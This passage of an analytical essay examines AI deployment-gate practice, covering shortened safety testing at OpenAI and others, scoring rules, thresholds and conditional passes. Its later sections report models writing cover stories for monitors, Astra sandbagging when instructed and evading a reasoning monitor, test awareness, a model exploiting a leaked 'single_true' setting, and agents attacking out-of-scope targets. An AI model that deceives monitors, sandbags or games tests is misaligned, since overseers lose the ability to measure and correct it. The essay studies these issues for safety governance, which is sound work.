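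The difference between overruling a review and rewriting it matters. Overruling it can be defensible if the decision owner has read the recommendation to hold. Google restricted access to Bard at first, and a chatbot of that generation could do only limited damage. But if somebody removes the recommendation before the document reaches the decision owner, the leaders choose without knowing that their own reviewers wanted to stop. Aldrich and Moore were in that position on the night before Challenger flew. The public accounts do not establish whether Google's leaders were too. Either way, reviewers concluded that the system was not ready, and the company launched it within weeks. This is the most specific report from these years of a company setting aside a review's verdict.

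### The GPT-4 test in India

By late 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, and each company was supposed to get the board's approval before any risky release of OpenAI's models. Without that approval, Microsoft then tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model.

The New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Culture of Secrecy* (Roose, 2024) made the story public in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it approved it later. The Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025)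 reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board at which nobody had mentioned it.

This is the best-established case of the group because Microsoft eventually confirmed the main fact, but it does not support any of the three claims. Nobody says that the testers were short of time or that the evidence was poor, and there was no verdict to ignore because nobody had asked for one. The role of launch pressure is also an inference. Microsoft badly wanted to get ahead of Google in search, which gave it a motive to skip the board, but the people running the test may have thought that a small trial in one country did not count as a deployment.

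### GPT-4o and the launch party

GPT-4o was the first major model to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023. At the time, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, and could release it only if every score was medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date and announced the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

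The Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that OpenAI squeezed the framework's tests into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One person told the reporters, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team that ran the tests said that the time had been tight and that the company was rethinking its approach, but that the tests were sufficient. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI had held back some of the model's audio and video features to continue safety work on them.

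The launch party is the detail most people remember, but it is the weakest evidence, because companies have to book rooms in advance and can cancel them. It does show that people expected a pass, and that expectation makes a hold harder to order.

Better evidence of harm came four months later, when Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that the safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The first results, from incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to launch. People familiar with the project said that an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion, the ability to talk people into changing their beliefs or doing something dangerous. If that is right, the short schedule did make the evidence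 worse, because the quick check missed something that a slower one found.

The nine-day timeline probably did not change the verdict. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated the model's persuasive power just inside the medium range, and the framework allowed the release of models rated medium, so a careful test in May should also have produced a pass. But OpenAI did not know that when it launched, and a model whose true score was high could also have passed in those nine days.

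Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned that same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that products had taken priority over the company's safety culture. Leike was well placed to observe the company, but his criticism covered several years and did not target the GPT-4o tests, so it adds little to the other accounts of them.

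### From months to days

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, April 2025) described the same pressure on testing time as a general practice at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The eight people said the company was trying to keep up with competitors that were releasing models every few weeks.

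The article also contains two complaints about the evidence itself. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former staff said OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then released a later version. Further training can change what a model can do, so tests of a checkpoint support a launch only to the extent that the released model behaves the same way. OpenAI responded that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the released models. It also said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

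METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, raised a similar concern under its own name. It reported in the same month that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would draw better performance from the model. A test that understates what a model can do may place it below a gate's threshold when the model is actually above it. METR did not say that this had happened with o3, and nobody in the Financial Times account described a launch that went ahead after bad test results.

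The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and the company spent part of those six months building safeguards that later models could reuse. The right comparison is between the time available and how much is new in a model, but no outsider has those figures.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta planned to have software handle up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in the NPR article *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Until then, human reviewers had considered whether a new feature or a change to an algorithm might harm users' privacy, endanger children or spread false information, and a product usually could not launch without their approval. Under the plan, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision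 with a list of requirements, and the team itself would confirm that it had met them before launch.

Most of these reviews covered ordinary product changes, so Meta's process is only partly a deployment gate for AI systems. However, NPR reported that the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety too. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would mean higher risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, citing its progress with automation.

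An automated reviewer has one advantage over a human reviewer, who may approve a launch for fear of angering a vice-president and damaging their career. But the software relies on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, and the team wants to launch. The pressure therefore moves to the person filling in the form and to whoever sorts proposals into low-risk and complicated ones. If a team can get an instant pass by describing its feature as routine, the launch decision is effectively made at the sorting step.

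### The warnings of autumn 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Unlike most of the earlier critics, he gave his name.

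Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to achieve the level of care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also quotes him saying that his former colleagues are smart and "try to make good choices". He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Cooper and Zhao recommend much the same approach for commercial products. Both versions are weak when a failure could be severe or slow to appear. Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow from nuclear power. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that layers of backup and slow planning in that industry keep a single human mistake from ending in disaster.

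In the essay, as translated into Chinese in 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson also writes that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and that he knew of no colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. His most concrete example is an internal experiment in which a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut the model down until a person stopped the run two and a half hours later. That is a serious lapse, but it happened before any deployment gate, and it shows little about whether the verdicts at those gates followed the evidence.

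OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. Robinson's criticism still applies, because it was mainly about the standard of care. A company can faithfully apply the rules of its deployment gate even when those rules assume that most mistakes can be repaired after launch.

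*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Employees who knew the models told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some wanted the companies to keep their best models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

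These fears are about future verdicts. The models had not yet been released, and Mills's sources said the companies had struggled to make them safe enough, so the gates appeared to be working. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

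Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Models trained by trial and reward also get better at gaming their tests. More testing time won't fix this if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, so the evidence can get worse even at a company that gives its testers all the time they ask for.

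### Which cases support which claim

| Case | Less testing time | Worse evidence | Verdict against the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Pressure to go faster, but no figures | No claim | Reported; Gennai says senior leaders shared the decision |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No claim | No claim | No verdict before the test |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes, seven to nine days | Probably, on persuasion | No |
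| OpenAI's models, 2025 | Yes, from months to days | Reported; OpenAI disagrees | No claim |
| Meta's reviews, 2025 | Yes, instant decisions | Feared | No claim |
| Robinson's essay, 2026 | Implied by the "sprints" | Partly | No specific launch |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | No claim | Yes, models that hide their reasoning | Feared for the future |

The best-supported claim is that testing time fell, at least at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. The company agrees that it fell and disputes only whether that mattered. The evidence that testing got worse is moderate. The evidence that companies ignore their own reviewers, which is what many readers take from these stories, comes mainly from Bard, an early 2023 product whose review was largely voluntary. Frontier developers have since adopted written frameworks with thresholds, which may have made outright overrides of reviewers rarer but may also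 have moved the pressure earlier, to decisions about how long to test and how to score the results.

### When a shorter test is as good as a long one

OpenAI's defence of its shorter schedules is correct in principle, because faster testing can make up for having less time. Suppose a team looking for a dangerous flaw in a model has the same chance of finding it each day and takes 60 days on average. It would find the flaw 95% of the time if given 180 days, but only 11% of the time if given seven. If automation lets the team search 26 times as fast, seven days are as good as 180. Software can try thousands of attacks overnight, and by 2026 AI agents could do much of the work that once needed skilled testers.

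Reusing safeguards can also save time legitimately. If a new model uses the same filter as the last one, the company does not need to retest the whole filter, but it still has to check that the filter works with the new model, which may be able to phrase a harmful answer in a way the old model never did.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the work can be divided, so that 26 parallel searches achieve as much as one long search. Some of the work can't be, because a tester may need to learn how a model behaves before she can think of the right attack. The second is that the automated search is capable of finding the flaw. If nobody has written a test for a certain kind of failure, repeating the other tests will not reveal it. The GPT-4 tester's remark about dangers that surfaced after two months is a warning about this problem, though it dates from a time when people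 did most of the testing by hand.

A company could test whether the fast procedure catches as many flaws as the slow one by planting known flaws in a model, having separate teams use the two procedures, and counting how many flaws each team finds. It could also rerun the fast tests on an old model whose faults were discovered after its release. In their replies to reporters, OpenAI and Meta described automation and expressed confidence in it but offered no such comparison, so their defence, though plausible, remains unproven.

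### What the leaks leave out

Leaks over-represent failed reviews because people rarely call a reporter about a review that went well. If a panel delays a model by two weeks while engineers fix a fault, and the model then launches, nobody has a grievance and the public never hears about it. The cases from these years therefore cannot show how common failures are. Five reports of bad reviews could mean that there were ten bad reviews and half leaked, or that there were fifty and a tenth leaked.

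Some bad reviews presumably go unreported too, because employees may have confidentiality agreements and valuable shares, and those who raise concerns can lose their jobs. Three OpenAI safety researchers lost theirs in October 2026 in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

Leaks are also more likely to reveal facts that employees can easily learn. Anyone at a company can find out when the launch party is and how many days the testers had. Far fewer people know what the tests found, and fewer still were in the room when somebody decided what the results meant. This may partly explain why the record contains so much about lost testing time and so little about ignored evidence.

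## How scores drift from the evidence, and scoring rules that prevent it

Somebody turns the test results into scores before the verdict. The scores can drift from the evidence at this step even if nobody hides a result or lies, because people choose which items to score, how to combine the scores and what total is good enough. If they make these choices late, they already know what score they need to launch.

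### Five scores, one of them bad

Suppose a panel rates five parts of a system's safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and passes any system that averages at least 3.5. Testers find an easy way around one system's safeguards, so the panel gives it 1 for resistance to misuse. It also gets 5 for privacy, 5 for accuracy, 4 for reliability and 4 for child protection. Its average is 3.8, so it passes.

Averaging scores lets good privacy make up for bad security. This is a poor way to judge safeguards, because an attacker will target the weakest one. A panel can also dilute a bad score by adding items. If it adds five easy items and the system scores 5 on each, the average rises to 4.4, even though the safeguards are as easy to get around as before.

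A floor rule stops the launch if any score falls below a set minimum. With a floor of 3, the 1 for misuse is enough to stop this system. But the floor also gives the team a reason to avoid the misuse test. If the team postpones it until after the launch and the panel marks the item "not assessed", the other four scores average 4.5 and none is below 3. The system now passes with a higher average than before, only because the panel knows less about it. So a floor rule also needs a rule that gives any item without evidence the lowest score.

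| How the panel scores the same system | Average | Lowest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 3.8 | 1 | Pass |
| Average only, misuse "not assessed" | 4.5 | 4 | Pass |
| Average and a floor of 3 | 3.8 | 1 | Stop |
| Average and a floor of 3, misuse "not assessed" | 4.5 | 4 | Pass |
| Average and a floor of 3, untested items score 1 | 3.8 | 1 | Stop |

Floor rules can wrongly stop a safe system, because test results are noisy and every extra item is another chance to fail by bad luck. If a safe system has a 5% chance of a falsely low score on each item, a floor rule stops it 23% of the time with five items and 64% of the time with twenty. Repeating only the tests that come out badly reduces these errors but biases the result toward passing. If a test catches a real flaw 80% of the time and the team may try once more after a failure, the flaw gets through 36% of the time instead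 of 20%. It is fairer to decide beforehand how often to run each test and to combine all the runs. A floor also concentrates pressure on the reviewer who gave the low score, because everybody can see that this one 2 has to become a 3.

A panel that counted missing evidence as failure for every harm would never launch anything, because some harms take months of use to appear and no test before launch can rule them out. This tempts people to take those harms off the list. The organisation should therefore settle the list before the results arrive, and match each item to a test that somebody can run.

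### When the model refuses to answer

On a test of a dangerous capability, a high score counts against launch. For missing evidence to count against launch too, evaluators must assume that the model could have answered the questions it refused. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model on 3 September 2026, shows how much this assumption can matter.

One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. The threshold is 80%, the score a group of experts got when their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. Whether Astra reached that threshold depends on how its refusals are scored. It got 63.3%, but it refused or only partly answered 16 questions, as OpenAI had trained it to, and if those count as correct it got 90%. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit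 that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions when calculating scores. By that method, Astra answered 38 of 44 questions correctly, or 86%.

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached the company's "High" level for biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
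|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on two tests if refusals count as wrong and on three if they count as right. OpenAI counted them as right and treated the model as High. This overstates what Astra can do, since it would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong, but it errs on the safe side. A better remedy is to test a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI's framework calls for such a version, and the company used one in its biology tests for the next level up, "Critical".

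### Thresholds that move

A panel that sees an average score of 3.4 before setting the pass mark can usually find reasons to set it at 3.3. Writing the pass mark down before the tests run prevents this. OpenAI does this with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. But the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. OpenAI publishes the thresholds in its system cards when it launches a model, so for a new test outsiders cannot easily check whether the company set the threshold before seeing the score.

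Astra's tests for Critical biology show the difficulty. OpenAI introduced three new tests and set their thresholds by drawing on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, an approach it described as preliminary. It started work on replacing its old tests before it tested Astra, but it does not say whether it had chosen the new thresholds by then. The timing probably made no difference to the verdict on the new tests, because Astra missed all three thresholds by a wide margin. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on one and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. The closest result came from an older test, which asks the model to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which was also preliminary. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

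A fixed threshold is a problem when the test behind it turns out to be bad. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of the model worked out that exactly one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". Nobody setting a threshold beforehand could have allowed for that. A reasonable compromise is to let people correct thresholds between launches but only tighten them during a launch.

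Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves more room to change a threshold after a model reaches it. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be approaching a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm if nothing were done to prevent it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it decides that the model is still far away and the risks are acceptable, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This can be right when the alert came too early, but a team about to launch a model would also have a motive to do it. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to review the decision.

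Having no number at all is worse. OpenAI found misbehaviour substantially harder to detect from Astra's written reasoning than from earlier models' reasoning. It launched Astra anyway and promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit", without saying what the limit was. Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that it was unclear what the limit could be if Astra had not already reached it. Unless OpenAI sets a figure first, the panel that reviews the next model will have to choose the limit after seeing that model's results.

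### Who should write the stopping rule

Choosing a threshold in advance may not be enough if the people who choose it also want the launch. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested this in experiments where senior executives had to decide whether to stop a new product after its launch had failed. The executives were strongly biased towards keeping it, the same escalation of commitment that Staw had studied in students. The researchers then tested five ways to reduce the bias.

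Giving the executives better information, or asking them at launch to write their own rule for when to stop, made little difference. Handing the decision to somebody new worked best, and committing the executives to a preset rule worked almost as well, though neither removed the bias completely.

The study does not explain why people's own rules failed, but people may write lenient rules for projects they believe in. That would be a problem for AI companies, whose safety frameworks are mostly rules they write for themselves. The comparison is loose, because an executive in an experiment has no bonus at stake and is deciding whether to stop a product that has already failed in the market, while a reviewer at a deployment gate is deciding whether to hold one that has not yet launched. The reviewer has more to lose and less proof of failure, which probably makes the real decision harder.

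Later work found that bringing in somebody new does not always help. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, separated the effect of having made the first decision from the effect of having believed in the product, which earlier experiments had mixed together. They varied how involved managers were in the launch decision, how favourable the early information was and how badly the product then did, and they measured the managers' beliefs before and after the bad news. Managers who had no part in the first decision still stuck with a failing product, mainly because they gave too much weight to their early optimism when the bad news came. A new reviewer who starts by reading the team's enthusiastic summary can therefore develop the same bias. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives Lyndon Johnson as an example of a new decision maker who did not help. He inherited a commitment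 of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, and it had grown to 537,000 near the end of his administration.

Keeping the same decision maker can even be better. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a real option, a limited commitment that the manager could extend or drop after a particular event. Managers who had seen the project this way from the start took bad news about that event more seriously and escalated their commitment less. Deployment reviewers could do the same by approving each stage of development only until the misuse test results are in, so that everyone expects the next decision to depend on them. Together, the experiments support having somebody outside the team set the rule and showing new reviewers the raw results before the team's account of them.

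### Scoring alone, and showing the evidence

If the chair of a panel opens the meeting by saying that the system looks ready, the reviewers who score it afterwards will find it harder to give a low score. If five reviewers, including the chair, each have a 70% chance of judging a system correctly and judge it independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If the other four follow the chair, the panel will be right only 70% of the time. A rule that reviewers submit their scores privately before anyone speaks counters this.

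Even when all five reviewers score privately, they may make the same mistake if they relied on the same slides. Discussion also matters, because one reviewer may know something that should change everyone's mind, such as a fault in the test. The panel can let reviewers revise their scores after talking, as long as it keeps the originals and anyone who changed a 2 to a 4 explains why.

Another rule is that every score must cite a test result. This stops a reviewer from giving a 4 because the team seems competent, and it lets others check the result. But the cited result can be wrong. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on its health tests because it had set the tests up wrongly. An accurate result can also mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that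 the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. A careful reviewer could have found this problem by following the citation, but only by reading more than the score.

### Scores for a model that no longer exists

The panel may also be scoring an earlier checkpoint of the model, as former OpenAI staff complained. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That version may well have been close enough to the final model, but somebody has to support the claim that it was representative.

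A strict rule would void a score whenever the model changes. A company that updates its models every few weeks would then be testing constantly, so Google and OpenAI limit retesting to significant changes. Google repeats its full capability assessment if it thinks a new version's meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. OpenAI's rule covers small updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

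Nobody can know about an unexpected increase in capability without testing for it. Google therefore runs lighter checks on various versions after further training, including general benchmarks and sometimes short forms of its danger tests. These checks are meant to detect a more capable model. An update that made a model more willing to answer dangerous questions, but no more capable, would not meet Google's two conditions for a new capability assessment. A company could cover this case by rerunning a small, fixed set of safeguard tests on the exact version it intends to ship and cancelling the old scores if the results differ by more than chance.

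### Fixed rules against expert judgement

Scoring rules take discretion away from experts, who tend to dislike that. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it makes predictions worse. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour that allowed a comparison between experts' judgement and a mechanical method, such as a statistical formula. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

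This evidence only partly supports fixed rules for AI launches. A formula for predicting relapse can learn from thousands of patients whose outcomes doctors already know. Nobody has thousands of AI launches with known outcomes, so a floor of 3 is itself somebody's judgement. A fixed rule would probably still be consistent, giving the same verdict on the same evidence however close the launch date is. Research in this field also suggests that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it, which favours having experts score each item and using a rule to turn the scores into a verdict.

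OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, only inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", for example about how sound the tests were. The company has a good argument for this, because no benchmark captures its definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.

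In Astra's case, judgement made the rating stricter. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on test results and expert assessments. The evidence at launch was still mixed. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the build lacked some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's panel did not use Irregular's result to justify a lower rating, though it could have.

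But the Critical rating did not stop the launch, because the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The framework requires a target for how well each safeguard must work, but it gives no figures, and whether the safeguards are sufficient overall remains a matter of judgement. So OpenAI used its discretion twice, first cautiously to rate the danger and then to approve the launch. An asymmetric rule, under which experts could override the thresholds to hold a launch but not to allow one, would keep the benefits of judgement and remove most of the temptation. The drawback is that when a test raised a false alarm, the panel would have to repair the test before it could pass the system.

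### Safety cases

Google DeepMind (2025) also describes its assessments as "holistic", but once a model reaches a critical capability level, its framework requires a safety case in addition to scores before external release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that novices cannot get help with a weapon because the model refuses nearly all such requests, a filter catches most of the answers it does give, and staff ban the accounts of people who keep trying. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

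A safety case, unlike a score, lets a reviewer see what the verdict depends on. A reviewer can't tell from a misuse score of 4 whether anybody tested the filter with the new model, but can easily spot a claim about the filter that has no evidence. A safety case also puts the burden of proof back on the team that wants to launch, which is where Thiokol's managers had thought it lay until the night before Challenger flew.

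A safety case's weakness is that the developer writes it. It can be persuasive and still omit an attack that nobody thought of, and reviewers may find it easier to check the claims it makes than to notice a missing one. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and its framework gives no figure for an acceptable risk. The framework also allows the company to consider what other public models can already do. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the same safety case may become acceptable without any change in Google's own evidence. This is partly reasonable, since the extra harm from a second such model may be small, but it is another way for verdicts to drift from test results. Thresholds and safety cases work better together. A company can use a threshold fixed in advance to determine when it needs a safety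 case and which results would invalidate it, then use the safety case to explain what the results mean.

### What Astra's results could not show

All these rules assume that test results reflect how the model will behave after launch, which has become doubtful for the most capable models.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation meant to look like ordinary work. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's more artificial tests, Astra's figure was 41% at one setting and 51% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

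In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This suggests that the improvement is real, but the check misses any suspicions a model doesn't write down, and Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models did.

A model might also sandbag, which means doing badly on a test on purpose to appear less dangerous than it is. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that if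 the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Transformer left out "reliably" when it quoted this sentence, which made the conclusion sound more absolute than it was.

These experiments show that Astra can hide poor performance when told to, but not that it does so on its own. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that he was "very worried" that it was doing so on safety tasks it disliked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none. Under OpenAI's framework, suspected sandbagging is handled by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. That is the right approach, and it matches the treatment of refusals. But nobody knows how much to add to the score, because deliberate wrong answers, unlike refusals, may go unnoticed.

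The results that OpenAI publicised most have a similar limit. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, told readers not to be reassured, because he thought a drop from a high rate to almost zero looked like a patch for one specific behaviour. OpenAI replies that it did not train Astra on copies of this test. The AI Security Institute's results give Greenblatt some support. In a different simulated hacking exercise, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so the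 institute could not tell whether it would do the same outside one.

On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment" and cited the new tests and the coding simulation. Six days later, on 9 September, the company added limitations to the alignment section of the system card. It warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh the results together with the model's awareness of tests and the gaps in monitoring. It also added a sentence to the card's opening summary pointing readers to these limitations.

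OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the most awkward findings from the start, including Apollo's caveat and the sentence about sandbagging. The update came after the model was on sale and changed how much could be concluded from the alignment results. OpenAI's panel saw an internal report with more detail than the public card, so it may have known all this when it recommended the launch. A gate can remove doubt about what the panel knew by requiring testers to write the limits of each result beside its score before the vote.

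## Conditional passes and the case for banning them in high-risk launches

Even when careful scoring shows that a system isn't ready, a panel usually finds it easier to agree on a conditional pass than on a hold. A conditional pass keeps the launch date and leaves the missing work for later.

### Why a divided panel agrees on one

The company described earlier has run only 120 of its 200 required hours of attack tests. Two of its five reviewers want to wait for the other 80 hours, and three want to launch. Either a hold or a plain pass would overrule one of these groups. With a conditional pass, the panel lets the model launch and orders the testers to finish within a month, so the majority keeps its date and the minority gets its testing. Nobody has to refuse anything, and the written verdict looks stricter than a plain pass because it contains demands.

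The option also reduces the blame each reviewer risks. In the earlier model, a reviewer who considers only the consequences for herself passes any system whose chance of serious failure is below D/(qB), which was 0.25 with the original numbers. If she attaches a condition and the system later fails, she can say that she spotted the problem and someone else neglected it. If that halves the blame, B falls from 20 to 10 and her threshold rises to 0.5. Even if she sincerely wants the work done, she now passes systems she would otherwise have held.

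### Why the work goes unfinished

Before the launch, the people who most want it have the strongest reason to finish the testing, because they cannot sell the model until they do. Afterwards, the testers needed for the same 80 hours of work are also needed for the next model, the engineers who could fix a fault have moved on to other work, and the reviewers can no longer withhold approval.

A team can be likely to meet each condition of a conditional pass but unlikely to meet them all. If a launch has three independent conditions and the team has an 80% chance of meeting each on time, its chance of meeting all three is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With five conditions the chance falls to 33%, and with ten it falls to 11%. Real conditions are seldom independent, since one overworked team may be responsible for all of them. In the extreme case, where the team meets either all of its conditions or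 none, it has an 80% chance of meeting all three, but every failure leaves all three unmet.

In principle the panel can still demand that the company withdraw the system, but withdrawing a product that people use is more damaging than delaying one they have never had. Suppose, as before, that the company loses 1 unit from a delay and 100 from a serious failure, so it should delay whenever the chance of failure is above 0.01. Once customers have built the system into their work, the company may lose 10 units by withdrawing it, and should do so only if the chance is above 0.1. If the late tests put the chance at 0.05, the company should not have launched the system, but on these figures it should now leave it on the market. Launching before the tests were finished is enough to make the standard ten times looser, even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly.

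AI companies have one advantage here, because they can often repair a model that runs on their own servers without taking it away from users. But once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall them.

### What happens if everybody forgets

People use the word "condition" for arrangements that differ greatly in strength. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if everyone forgot the condition the day after the meeting.

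| Condition | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|
| Finish the 80 hours of testing before launch | The model does not launch |
| Finish the 80 hours within a month of launch | The model stays on sale, partly tested |
| Report misuse to the panel every month | The reports stop and the model stays on sale |
| Serve only 50 named organisations until the panel votes again | Nobody else can log in |

A condition that the team must meet before anyone is exposed to the system is effectively a hold, with clear terms for lifting it. If the condition is due after launch, the panel has only the team's promise, and the system stays live if everyone forgets it. A limit built into the software, such as a list of permitted customers or a block on certain requests, protects people even when nobody is paying attention. But such a limit can fail, so the panel needs evidence that it works before relying on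 it. The panel also needs to know who can lift the limit, because if a sales manager can edit the customer list, the protection still depends on that manager leaving it alone.

### The drug regulator's conditional passes

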